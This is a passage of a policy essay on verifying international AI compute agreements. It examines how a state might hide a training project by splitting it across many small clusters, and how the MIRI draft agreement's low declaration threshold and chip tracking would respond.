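A search for buildings can detect only sites above a certain size, but the danger depends on the total compute across all sites. If a method finds sites of 50,000 H100e but not sites of 5,000 H100e, a developer who can train at only one site has to stay below 50,000 H100e to avoid detection. A developer who can link many sites can use any number of 5,000 H100e sites, so the search would reliably detect only a much larger total, or no total at all.

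Splitting a training run between cities makes it less efficient, because connections between cities are slower than the cables inside a data center and chips spend more time waiting for each other's results. If a split run were half as efficient, the project would need twice as many chips for the same work. It would be harder to find in satellite images, but more chips would be unaccounted for. Splitting a run therefore hides a project best when outsiders can't count chips.

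There is little evidence on how well distributed training works. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a defence of Plan A, says that the largest successful decentralised run reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model and used dedicated AI chips. It also cites Plan A's estimate that training one leading model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could borrow in secret.

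The estimate for phones and computers is good evidence against a secret project built from consumer devices. The 0.1% figure is weaker evidence about what a state could do, because it reflects what people have done so far, and a developer with access to one large data centre has had little reason to try anything harder. A government could link twenty sites with its own fibre and accept the wasted time. An analyst who has to rule out a hidden project should therefore assume, as Harack and colleagues cautiously do, that training across many sites will lose little efficiency.

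The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is stricter. It would require states to declare and monitor any cluster above 16 H100e, which is two ordinary AI servers. It would also restrict research into distributed training and ban training runs above $10^{24}$ calculations. One undeclared cluster of 16 H100s, running at 40% of its rated speed, would take about five years to reach that limit.

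A state could still link many clusters that are each too small to declare. Reaching the limit in a month would take about 1,000 H100e, or some 63 clusters of 16, and twice as many if splitting the run halved its efficiency. Each cluster would draw 18 to 26 kW with cooling, less than a supermarket, so satellites and power records would not reveal it. The draft therefore depends on counting chips at the factory, tracing the ones already sold, and encouraging people to report what they know. A discovery would, however, be much easier to interpret than it is now. If police found smuggled servers in a Chinese warehouse today, the servers could belong to any private reseller. Under the draft, an undeclared cluster of 17 H100s would itself be a violation, and its serial numbers could lead investigators to the rest.

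MIRI needs such a low threshold partly because its agreement would halt advanced AI development, whereas Plan A would let it continue under supervision. A member of the AI Futures Project argues that 100,000 hidden chips would give a state little advantage under Plan A, where everyone else has vastly more, but might give it a large advantage if the rest of the world had stopped AI development. Supporters of a halt reply that a state without new chips or an advanced robot industry would find it harder to turn a secret model into power, and that rivals who had just destroyed their own chip factories would punish cheating severely. Both arguments are plausible, but verifying a halt would be harder because verifiers would have to rule out thousands of hidden H100e, while under Plan A they might tolerate hundreds of thousands.
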